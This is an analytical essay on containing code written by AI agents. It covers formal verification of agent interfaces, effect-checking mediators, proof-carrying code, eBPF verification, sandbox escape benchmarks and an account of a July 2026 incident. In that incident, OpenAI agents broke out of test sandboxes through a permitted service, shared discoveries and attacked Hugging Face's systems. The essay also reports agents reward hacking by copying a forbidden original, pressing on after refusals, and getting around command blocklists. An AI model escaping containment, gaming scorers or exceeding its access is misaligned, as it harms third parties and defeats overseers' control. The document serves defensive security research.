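Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines, with four kinds of action. They proved that every recorded file read is inside a chosen workspace folder, every recorded tool call is on an allow list, and the number of steps stays within a limit. Dafny then translated the verified code into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted ones.

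Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times on two example agents, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent. A wrong specification is more dangerous than a wrong proof, which Dafny rejects.

In one of Moon and Varshney's own runs, Dafny accepted a proof of a condition that restricted nothing. The example agent kept a list of documents it had read, but the policy template had no field for such a list. The closest match was the template's list of tool calls. When the model writing the specification had access to the agent's code, it left the tool-call list empty throughout. The condition "every recorded tool call is on the allow list" was then true because there were no recorded tool calls, and nothing restricted the documents. The specification also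 passed three extra checks designed to catch empty or weak specifications. When the model had no access to the code, it used the tool-call field to stand for documents, so the condition applied to them. Moon and Varshney recommend a further check that each condition applies to something.

The wording of a condition also matters. The published PocketFlow lemma requires each recorded path to start with the workspace folder. Unless something resolves `..` and symbolic links first, a path can meet that requirement and still lead outside that folder, as the last path in the table does.

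After the proof, the operator does not have to trust the language model, but still has to trust the policy, the definitions of matching states and events, Dafny's checker and compiler, and a small piece of code that turns the model's output into an `Action`. The proof also does not fully cover the running Python, because the detailed version leaves out timing, simultaneous threads and hardware.

### Effects that bypass the interface

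The guarantee also depends on a premise that the proof doesn't establish. Moon and Varshney call it effect exclusivity, meaning that everything the agent can do to the outside world goes through the verified interface. Hempel and colleagues criticised agent frameworks for assuming this, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) likewise defines its monitor as one that decides every request.

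For PocketFlow, the premise is plausible if the model can only choose among the four kinds of action. It fails if a permitted tool runs generated Python in the same process, because that Python can open a file directly without the verified code receiving an `Action`. The theorem still holds for the events it describes, but those events no longer include everything that happens.

Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox. Nobody has proved the usual sandboxes correct in the same way, so when code tries to bypass the interface, the whole system is only as reliable as the sandbox. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let ordinary programs gain full control of a machine and had existed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026.

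Even if every effect starts with a modelled event, as the premise requires, the proof may guarantee very little. Suppose the toy system gains a fourth action, `Run(command)`, which passes any text to a shell. If the event is "a shell received this text" and the policy allows it, the premise holds and the proof is still valid. But it now guarantees only that the agent does nothing except read, write and delete inside the folder and run arbitrary shell commands. A shell command can delete the payroll file, so the agent is no longer confined.

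The policy could refuse every `Run`, but then the action is useless. Alternatively, it could describe what each command does to files and connections, but that would require a formal description of the shell and of every program it can start, including any that the model may have just written. Moon and Varshney accept that a general shell or code-execution action reduces their guarantee to whatever that action permits.

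This limits the result for generated code in particular, because running a generated program is an action of this kind. A useful theorem has to set the boundary lower and treat each request the program makes as an action. In an interpreter like Monty, those requests would be calls to a few host functions. A proof in Moon and Varshney's style looks feasible there, if we also assume that the program can reach things outside the interpreter only through those calls. A proof for Linux would be much larger, because it would have to cover about 300 system calls, with their shared descriptors and threads.

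### A write to the wrong block

The proof for the toy system also doesn't rule out a program overwriting the wrong report. In *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026) propose a mediator that checks whether an effect is the one somebody asked for. Their example is a disk driver, the program that turns the kernel's requests into commands for the disk. A language model could write a driver tuned to each machine's hardware and workload. Hu and colleagues assume that this driver may be hostile and nobody can undo a bad write.

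In this design, the driver only plans the commands. It cannot access the disk, and the mediator issues every command. Suppose the kernel asks to write eight blocks of data from memory buffer B to disk blocks 100 to 107.

1. The mediator records the request and passes it to the driver.
2. The driver asks which slots in the disk's command queue are free. The mediator answers and adds a token, a value that the driver can't forge. The token belongs to this request and this answer, and it expires.
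3. The driver proposes a command to write eight blocks from buffer B, starting at block 200, and returns the token.
4. The mediator takes a lock, so that nothing changes during the check, and confirms that the token is current. It then compares the command with its own record of the request. The starting block should be 100, so it rejects the command, and nothing reaches the disk.
5. Had the driver proposed block 100, the mediator would have issued the command itself. The specification lists three possible results: success, a device error or a partial write. The mediator records the result and reports it to the kernel.

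Each proposal uses up its token whether or not the mediator accepts it, so the driver can't repeat an approved proposal to get a second write. The driver may choose any free slot in the queue, but the request fixes every other field.

Common protections would miss this error. Block 200 is a legal address. The buffer is correct, so the hardware that limits which memory a disk may use would allow the command. A test suite might not cover this combination. The mediator detects the error by comparing the command with the original request.

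That comparison needs an exact request. The kernel gives a block number and a length, whereas the sales manager's request for "last quarter's figures" doesn't determine the right query. A mediator could check the quarter if the manager picked it from a menu, but it could not check whether the program should have left out cancelled orders unless someone had written that down too.

### Six conditions for a checkable boundary

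Hu and colleagues list six conditions that a boundary must meet for this kind of checking. They say that the commands a disk driver sends to its device can meet all six, but that a file system's raw block writes cannot.

| Condition | What the mediator needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | To recognise the operation from a single effect | A write to a directory's block may create a folder, remove one, rename one or corrupt it |
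| Observable inputs | To have every fact that the rule depends on | Whether a user may create a folder depends on who the user is, and block writes don't carry that |
| Correlation | To group effects into operations and put them in order | Several operations mix their unlabelled writes |
| Completeness | To receive every outside change | The driver shares writable memory with the kernel and changes it without a proposal |
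| Listed outcomes | To classify whatever the device returns | The device returns a result that the specification doesn't mention |
| Explicit durability | To check separately that data will survive a crash | The disk reports success while the data is still in its temporary memory |

Legibility, observable inputs and most of correlation depend on where the designer puts the boundary. If the boundary is too low, the mediator has to reconstruct the lost information, which means repeating much of the work of the code it checks. With careful engineering, the designer can provide completeness, listed outcomes and explicit durability at any level.

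Hu and colleagues conclude that a mediator should work at the level at which people write the rules. By that standard, a call to `query_orders` is a good place to enforce a rule about orders, while network bytes and Firecracker's disk blocks are poor ones. The text of a shell command is also a poor place to enforce rules because it is hard to interpret.

*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* is a position paper, with no implementation, measurements or formal proof. Hu and colleagues leave open how large the mediator would be, how often plans would go out of date and how much the lock would slow the disk. The slowdown is a serious question because modern disks get much of their speed from handling many commands at once. They also don't claim that their design requires trusting less code than a verified driver would.

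### Proofs that travel with a program

The main alternative is to check the whole program once, before it starts. In proof-carrying code, the program's producer does the hard part, which is constructing a proof that the program is safe. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a kernel that publishes a safety policy and accepts machine code from anyone who attaches a proof that the code obeys it.

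One of their policies concerns a table in the kernel's memory. Each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's program receives the address of its own entry. It may read both words, but may write the data only if the tag is not zero. A program that adds one to the data might look like this:

```
read the tag
read the data
add 1 to the data
if the tag is 0, stop
write the data back
```

The kernel works backwards through the instructions and collects a condition for each memory access. The tag must be readable, the data must be readable, and if the tag is not zero, the data must be writable. The policy grants exactly these rights, so the proof is short. Without the test in the fourth line, the program would need permission to write the data even when the tag was zero, and no valid proof would exist.

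The code's producer can be hostile without making the check unsafe. The kernel derives the conditions to be proved from the code it receives, so a proof that fits only some other program will fail. If someone changes the code and the old proof still passes, the changed code is safe too. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), notes that the receiver must trust only the simple program that checks proofs and the soundness of its own policy.

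Necula and Lee measured a one-time delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds to check the proof for each of a set of network filters. The filters then ran at full speed with no further checks. Finding the proofs was automatic because the filters had no loops, but Necula and Lee expected it to be the main obstacle for larger programs. Language models that write proofs as well as code may make proofs easier to find.

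### The eBPF verifier

Linux uses a related method for eBPF programs, small programs that users load into the kernel to filter network traffic or collect measurements. They normally come without a proof, and a part of the kernel called the verifier analyses them instead. According to the kernel's documentation page *eBPF verifier*, the verifier first checks the program's structure, rejecting unreachable instructions and loops, and then simulates every instruction along every path. Newer versions accept loops that are certain to end. eBPF Docs explains that a program that passes needs no time-consuming checks while it runs.

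The verifier rejects some safe programs because it keeps only a rough record of each value. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes n bytes at the start of an 800-byte buffer and then at most 800 − n bytes after them.

```
actual end of the second write:   n + (800 − n) = 800
verifier's estimate:              up to 800 + up to 800 = up to 1600
```

The verifier records that the starting point and the length each lie between 0 and 800, but not how the two are related, so it rejects the program.

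Two research projects add proof-carrying code for such cases. When the verifier can't show that an access is safe, it writes down the condition under which the access would fail. In the buffer example, the condition is that n is between 0 and 800 and the write ends after byte 800. An ordinary program outside the kernel then has to prove that this is impossible. The proof for the buffer has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

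The kernel's proof checker now has to be correct. In one of these projects, the checker was about 5,000 lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it while describing it formally. Some steps accepted any conclusion the user supplied, and the researchers showed that a forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program.

Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs, stays within its memory and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. It is also 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. Keel still depends on the original verifier to state the right condition, and on the C compiler and a formal description of the kernel functions it calls. *BeePL* (2025) cites several reports of logical errors that let unsafe programs through the verifier. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) adds that a mistake when the kernel translates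 an accepted program into machine code can undo what the verifier checked.

### Checking once or checking every effect

A check made in advance can reject a program before it has any effect, whereas a monitor may halt it halfway. An analysis of the program's text can also compare all its possible runs, so Schneider's limit doesn't apply to it. SPA uses this to catch leaks through branches that a program doesn't take, and TACIT's type checker likewise rejects code before it starts.

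Finding a proof for each program is harder to justify when a model writes the code. A network filter may handle millions of packets after one check, but a program that a model writes for a single sales report runs once, so the work of finding a proof benefits only that run. Hu and colleagues make the related point that each new version of a driver needs a new proof, while a mediator's specification stays the same however often a model rewrites the code.

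Hu and colleagues also object that a proof describes a model of the machine. If that model is wrong, or the running program is not the verified one, an effect that the proof ruled out can still happen without warning. A mediator checks the actual command at the last moment when it can refuse. They concede that a system with proofs all the way down to the hardware would not need a mediator, but few systems are close to that.

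The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the guarantees from monitors for AI agents cover only a single step or a short stretch of a task. Methods that explore all of an agent's possible future states can cover more, but realistic tasks have too many states to explore.

Checking code in advance suits memory access, which a program may perform billions of times, while checking during the run suits rarer operations such as sending a file. WebAssembly already combines the two. Its engine validates the code once, and the host can then check each call to an imported function. For the sales report, checking in advance can establish that the program reaches the outside only through `query_orders` and an upload function. If the upload address comes from the data, only a check during the run can establish where a particular upload is going.

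### What neither method covers

Neither method guarantees that useful work gets done. A mediator that refuses everything satisfies any safety property that permits doing nothing, including the policy in Moon and Varshney's theorem. A hostile driver can propose nothing, or keep choosing the worst permitted slot. Hu and colleagues suggest deadlines, limits on attempts and a fallback driver.

The proofs also mostly leave out timing. Necula and Lee's description of the processor omits its cache, timing and interrupts, and both 2026 designs exclude timing from their guarantees. A program can therefore use a covert channel while obeying a proven policy.

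If the specification is wrong, a correct proof establishes the wrong property. For example, a proof about the sales policy does not protect customer names that the policy never mentions. The rule against sending after reading also depends on what counts as sending, and Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some hard to find. Code can also have faults that the policy was never meant to cover. *Heimdall* (2026) reports nine bugs in real eBPF programs that the verifier accepts.

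Every proof here assumes that the layers below the one it covers work correctly. For PocketFlow, these include the Python runtime, the kernel and the hardware. For Keel, they include the compiler and the rest of the kernel. An attacker who exploits a flaw like Copy Fail can change the mediator's memory or bypass it. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to that machine because its assumptions don't hold there.

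## Is learned code harder to contain than code written by people?

A processor runs a program the same way no matter who wrote it, and a mediator receives only the effects the program requests. If the mediator decides every request correctly, it contains every program, which is why Moon and Varshney could prove their theorem for any action a model might return. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, makes the same point about prompt injection. An attacker who takes over a model gains nothing if the layer that executes its commands refuses the harmful action.

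Experience with human code also supports this view, because withstanding skilled attackers is already a hard test for a sandbox. Browsers run programs from any website without anyone reviewing them, and cloud companies run programs for customers who may be hostile to one another on the same computer. These sandboxes have had many flaws, and their makers keep having to repair them because attackers keep looking for more. People attack AI agents too. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and the rules required them to do so through ordinary use of each agent.

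But the argument assumes a correct mediator. Call the programs that can cause a forbidden effect despite the mediator its gap, G. The chance that a run does harm is then

```
p = P(the next program is in G)
```

If G is empty, p is zero for every author. Otherwise, p depends on who or what writes the programs, and the total risk also depends on how many programs run.

Many real policies have gaps. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a tool in which a language model proposes ways around lists of forbidden commands and a sandbox tests whether they work. Its developers tried it on 1,709 lists from GitHub, and 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass. Such lists are among the weakest forms of mediation, but they are common, so for many systems in use it does matter who writes the code.

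### New programs and old rules

A company that buys accounting software trusts it partly because the developers have reviewed it, other customers have run it for years, and each update changes only a small part. Learned code has no such history. If the sales manager asks for the report every quarter, the model may write a different program each time, and a reviewer who approved the one from July knows little about the one written in October.

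This matters only where safety depended on reviewing the program, and browsers never had that protection. An operator can also review the parts that stay the same, such as `query_orders`, the policy and the mediator. Another option is to save July's approved program and run it again in October.

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) gives a small example of how the work of reviewing rules can accumulate. Roy used Claude Code on scientific software while trying to keep some files out of the model's context. Over five weeks, he revised a list of forbidden commands four times to protect the same two locations. The revisions added 118, 13, 4 and finally 0 new command names, although the agent was doing ordinary research work throughout.

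A list of rules can still have gaps after it stops growing. Roy identified 15 routes by which a protected file could reach the model and concluded that five avoided both his permission rules and his sandbox. For example, the compiler had to read the protected files, and no rule could distinguish a normal build from a request for the compiler to print a file. He based most of these judgements on documentation and reasoning, and tried only two of the routes. Still, his experience suggests that review can fill only the gaps that a rule can cover.

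### Refusals and second attempts

When an ordinary program gets a permission error on a file, it usually stops or carries on without the file. An agent receives the error as text and can write another program. Most of the time this is useful. Roy counted 64 refused commands in seven weeks, and 54 of them were chains of commands in which only one part broke a rule. An agent that gave up after each of these would get little done.

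The drawback of refusals is that they also give an agent information about the policy. An agent that is told a path lies outside `/reports` learns which check its next program has to get past. A human attacker can use such messages too, but an agent may use them just to finish its task.

Models differ in how long they keep trying to escape a container. In March 2026, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues reported in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that models could often break out of containers that testers had deliberately left with a known weakness. When they failed, GPT-5.2 had stopped early in 92.3% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had always continued until they used up their allowance of tokens, the units of text a model processes.

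Persistence also contributed to a much more serious event. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), in July 2026 OpenAI's models left their isolated test environments through a service they were permitted to use and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. The models were taking a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI says the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible.

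An operator can respond to this by returning short refusals and ending a run after a set number of them, much as Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. The agent also needs an acceptable way to report that it can't do the task. OpenAI is now training models by rewarding them for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Models can make many attempts at low cost. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

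```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

For a chance of 1 in 100,000 per attempt, this gives the following results.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.99% |

After 100,000 attempts, the expected number of successes is one. The chance of at least one success is only 63%, because some series of 100,000 attempts produce more than one success and others produce none.

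A thousand agents that each run a hundred programs make 100,000 attempts. Many of the escape attempts that Marchand and colleagues report cost about a dollar each. At that price, 100,000 attempts would cost about $100,000, though short programs cost far less.

However, as with the attacks on AgentBouncer, real attempts aren't independent. A model given the same task often writes nearly the same program, and a mediator that refuses one copy will refuse the others. The chance of success also differs between sandboxes. Suppose nine out of ten installations of a sandbox have no gap, and the tenth has one that the model finds with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per attempt. The average chance is still 1 in 100,000. But if someone picks an installation at random and makes 100,000 attempts on it, the chance of success is about

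```
0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.99995 ≈ 10%
```

instead of 63%. Raising the number of attempts to a million barely changes this, because nine of the ten installations have no gap to find. When p is zero, the formula gives zero for any n. If an interpreter has no host function for deleting orders, the millionth program can't delete them any more than the first could, provided that the interpreter itself has no flaw.

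Attempts can also succeed much sooner than the formula predicts if one attempt can use the results of another. Suppose an escape takes two steps, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. Agents that always start from scratch must complete both steps in the same attempt, which takes a million attempts on average. If they can save and share the result of the first step, they need about 2,000 attempts, 1,000 for each step.

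OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work alone, but in July they shared discoveries in this way through the permitted service. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Separate sandboxes therefore need separate storage, and any service they share needs its own mediator.

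Someone can also stop the attempts. If each attempt succeeds with chance p, and otherwise triggers an alarm that ends the series with chance q, the chance of success before the alarm is

```
p / (p + q)
```

If p is 1 in 100,000 and q is 1 in 1,000, this is about 1%, no matter how many attempts the attacker planned. In later runs of Marchand and colleagues' test, models often crashed their own sandbox, which would attract attention in a real system. All 14 of Claude Mythos Preview's failures involved an unresponsive sandbox.

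An alarm reduces the risk only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's technical report says a monitoring tool raised an alert about its agents' activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

### Training against a checker

So far, p has stayed the same or changed only as agents shared results, but training can also change it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many programs, a checker scores them, and training makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the checker has a gap, programs that exploit it can also score highly, so training makes programs like them more likely too.

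Suppose that, at the start of training, 1 program in 100,000 uses such a gap. At least one such program will probably appear in the first 100,000. If each later round of training doubled the odds that a program uses the gap, then 17 rounds would raise those odds from 1 in 100,000 to about 1.3 to 1, and more than half of all programs would use it. Real training is less regular than this, but it can make a rare accident common.

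OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library during training without access to the original. The agent used a flaw in the test to obtain the original, copied it and received a high score. Cheating of this kind became more common during the training runs behind the July incident, and OpenAI says that rewarding it may have contributed to what the model did later. The increase fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because models also become more capable during training.

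The agents' behaviour in July also suggests that training had led them to focus on how their work would be scored. METR judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the right answers but kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found them.

These gaps were in tests, not in a mediator for deployed code, but the same process could affect a mediator if its refusals lowered a model's score in training. The model could then score equally well by writing harmless programs or by writing harmful ones that the mediator fails to recognise. Developers can guard against this by keeping some checks out of training and using them to look for harmful programs that the other checks miss.

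People who write malware test it against virus scanners before they release it, but learned code can come to evade checks through training without anyone intending it.

### Tests of code-interpreter agents

Several benchmarks test what happens when someone asks a model with a code interpreter to do harm. Their results depend both on how willing the model is to write the harmful program and on how strong the sandbox is.

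```
P(harm) = P(model writes a harmful program)
          × P(the program takes effect, once written)
```

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), an early example from Meta, measures only whether models comply with malicious requests. It uses 500 prompts in five categories, such as gaining extra privileges or attacking other systems. A second model judged whether each answer complied, and nobody ran the code. The models complied with 35% of requests on average, with a range of 13% to 47%. Bhatt and colleagues called a hardened sandbox the first priority and treated refusals as an extra layer of protection.

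*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested seven models from OpenAI and Google in the interpreters that those companies host. Its 1,260 prompts asked for programs that use large amounts of processor time, memory or disk space. Sixty prompts asked directly. The other 1,200 added an innocent-sounding explanation, such as a need to calibrate a server, with 60 prompts for each of 20 explanations. The interpreters ran the generated code, and GPT-4.1 classified the outcomes.

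| Model | Refused | Completed the task | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% |

In the remaining cases, the models asked questions, suggested something safer, or wrote code that did not do the task. o4-mini refused most often but also completed the most tasks, so refusal rate alone is a poor guide to a model's willingness.

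The table contains little evidence about the sandboxes. Chua kept the requests within the usual limits of such interpreters. In one of his examples, the prompt asked for the largest array that would fit in two gigabytes, and the model created one of 1.9 gigabytes. Completing such a task shows only that the interpreter works. He treats a timeout as a sign of possible resource exhaustion, but it may equally mean that a limit stopped the program, and Google's interpreter has a documented limit of 30 seconds. A test of the sandbox would have to check whether the programs slowed down other customers or the host.

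Ba, Li and Li (2026) come closer in *CIBER* to separating an agent's willingness to run harmful code from the strength of its sandbox. They ran 57,000 attack cases on two agents, using 25 kinds of harm from RedCode, which also supplied AgentBouncer's test attacks. After each case, software inspected the container for changed files, new processes and similar effects, so an agent could not pass by refusing in words and then running the code anyway.

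Ba and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo in two agents, so the model is the same in both. OpenInterpreter gives the model a terminal with no filter, while OpenCodeInterpreter checks each program's syntax tree and runs it in a sandbox.

| Where the attacker put the harmful instruction or code | Success in OpenInterpreter | Success in OpenCodeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
| A forged conversation history | 87.1% | 66.9% |
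| The output of a tool or of the model's code | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| The user's prompt | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| A hidden trigger in the system prompt | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 60.0% |

Ba and colleagues conclude that a secure design sets a "safety floor" for weaker models. The table gives only limited support for this. The protected agent did much better against forged histories but worse against two of the other attacks, and the average difference was three percentage points. Across all seven combinations of model and agent, 56.3% of attacks succeeded when the prompts were in plain language.

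One part of the experiment does test the sandbox separately from the model. For attacks through outputs in OpenCodeInterpreter, the testers replaced the model's program with their own just before it ran, so the model could not refuse. Between 72.4% and 79.1% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The filter and sandbox therefore let about three-quarters of the harmful programs take effect.

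Ba and colleagues counted harm inside the test container, such as a deleted file, so their results do not mean that the programs escaped. In one scenario, listing the files in an application's folder also counted as harm, although many real tasks need that. No operator had written a policy for a particular task, so the figures measure the protection these agents offered as supplied and are weak evidence about a mediator with narrow rules.

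All three benchmarks leave out harm that nobody requested. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. None of the access-control papers in his survey addresses this problem.

Operators have one advantage with learned code: they can make the model that writes it less willing to attack, which they can't do with a hostile stranger on the web. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it, and found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. But that is a result from one test, and it may not last when someone finds a more persuasive prompt, whereas closing a gap in the mediator helps whatever the prompt.

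### Poor configuration or greater capability

The escape tests and the July incident have two possible explanations. The sandboxes may have been set up so badly that any determined attacker could have escaped, or the models may have become so capable that ordinary good practice no longer contains them.

Marchand and colleagues' first results mostly concern configuration. Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, a news report on the study, notes that every successful escape used a known weakness and that the tests found no new flaws. This is largely because the testers had planted only known weaknesses, so the result can't show whether the models would have found new flaws if there had been nothing easier to use.

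The models also found four routes the testers had not intended and had to close. Even specialists building an escape test made mistakes in its setup. Mistakes are probably more common elsewhere, since much open-source agent software relies on ordinary Docker containers. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat these as insufficient by default. They cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with the container inside it.

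Later results from the same tests support the capability explanation more. In the original tests, no model solved any task at the two highest difficulty levels. Within two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once in five attempts. The planted weaknesses were the same, so configuration can't explain the change. However, the newer models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the older ones, and success had already been rising with the number of tokens, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tokens.

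OpenAI's account of the July incident contains a good deal of evidence that the company was poorly prepared. It had switched off safeguards that its products normally have, and it was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. A team had also noticed forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

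The sandbox also had a design weakness: it blocked direct internet access but allowed access to a service that could reach the internet. This is a confused deputy problem, and complete mediation requires checking what such a service does for its clients. The incident is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that a correct mediator contains every program.

The flaws are evidence of greater capability because they were previously unknown, and OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. After an outage in early July, the company blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different unknown flaw, which would have remained even in a sandbox with every known fix. But these agents came from a model that had been training while others were already misusing the service, so they may have learned where to look.

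Greater capability and poor preparation were probably both necessary. The agents' capability explains how they found several new flaws in a short time, but it was because of poor preparation that flaws in one service were enough to reach the internet and that the activity went on for weeks. OpenAI is also reporting on its own failure, and it is less embarrassing to stress its models' abilities than ignored alerts.

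Controlled comparisons could show how much each factor contributed.

| Comparison | Result that points to configuration | Result that points to capability |
|---|---|---|
| Put older, weaker models in a copy of the July environment | They also get out | They stay inside |
| Put the July models in a sandbox with no shared services and every known weakness fixed | They stay inside | They still get out |
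| Give skilled people the July environment and a comparable budget | They find the flaws about as quickly | They find few of the flaws or take much longer |

OpenAI later strengthened isolation, extended monitoring and changed how it trains its models, all in the same period. Any of the three could explain a fall in escapes, so OpenAI's experience can't replace these experiments.

Marchand and colleagues rated each task by experts' estimates of how long an experienced security professional would need. A fair test of whether learned code is harder to contain would instead have people attempt the same tasks, and compare the success rate per attempt and the cost per success. A model that does no better than a person on each attempt could still be more dangerous if it can make a thousand times as many attempts.
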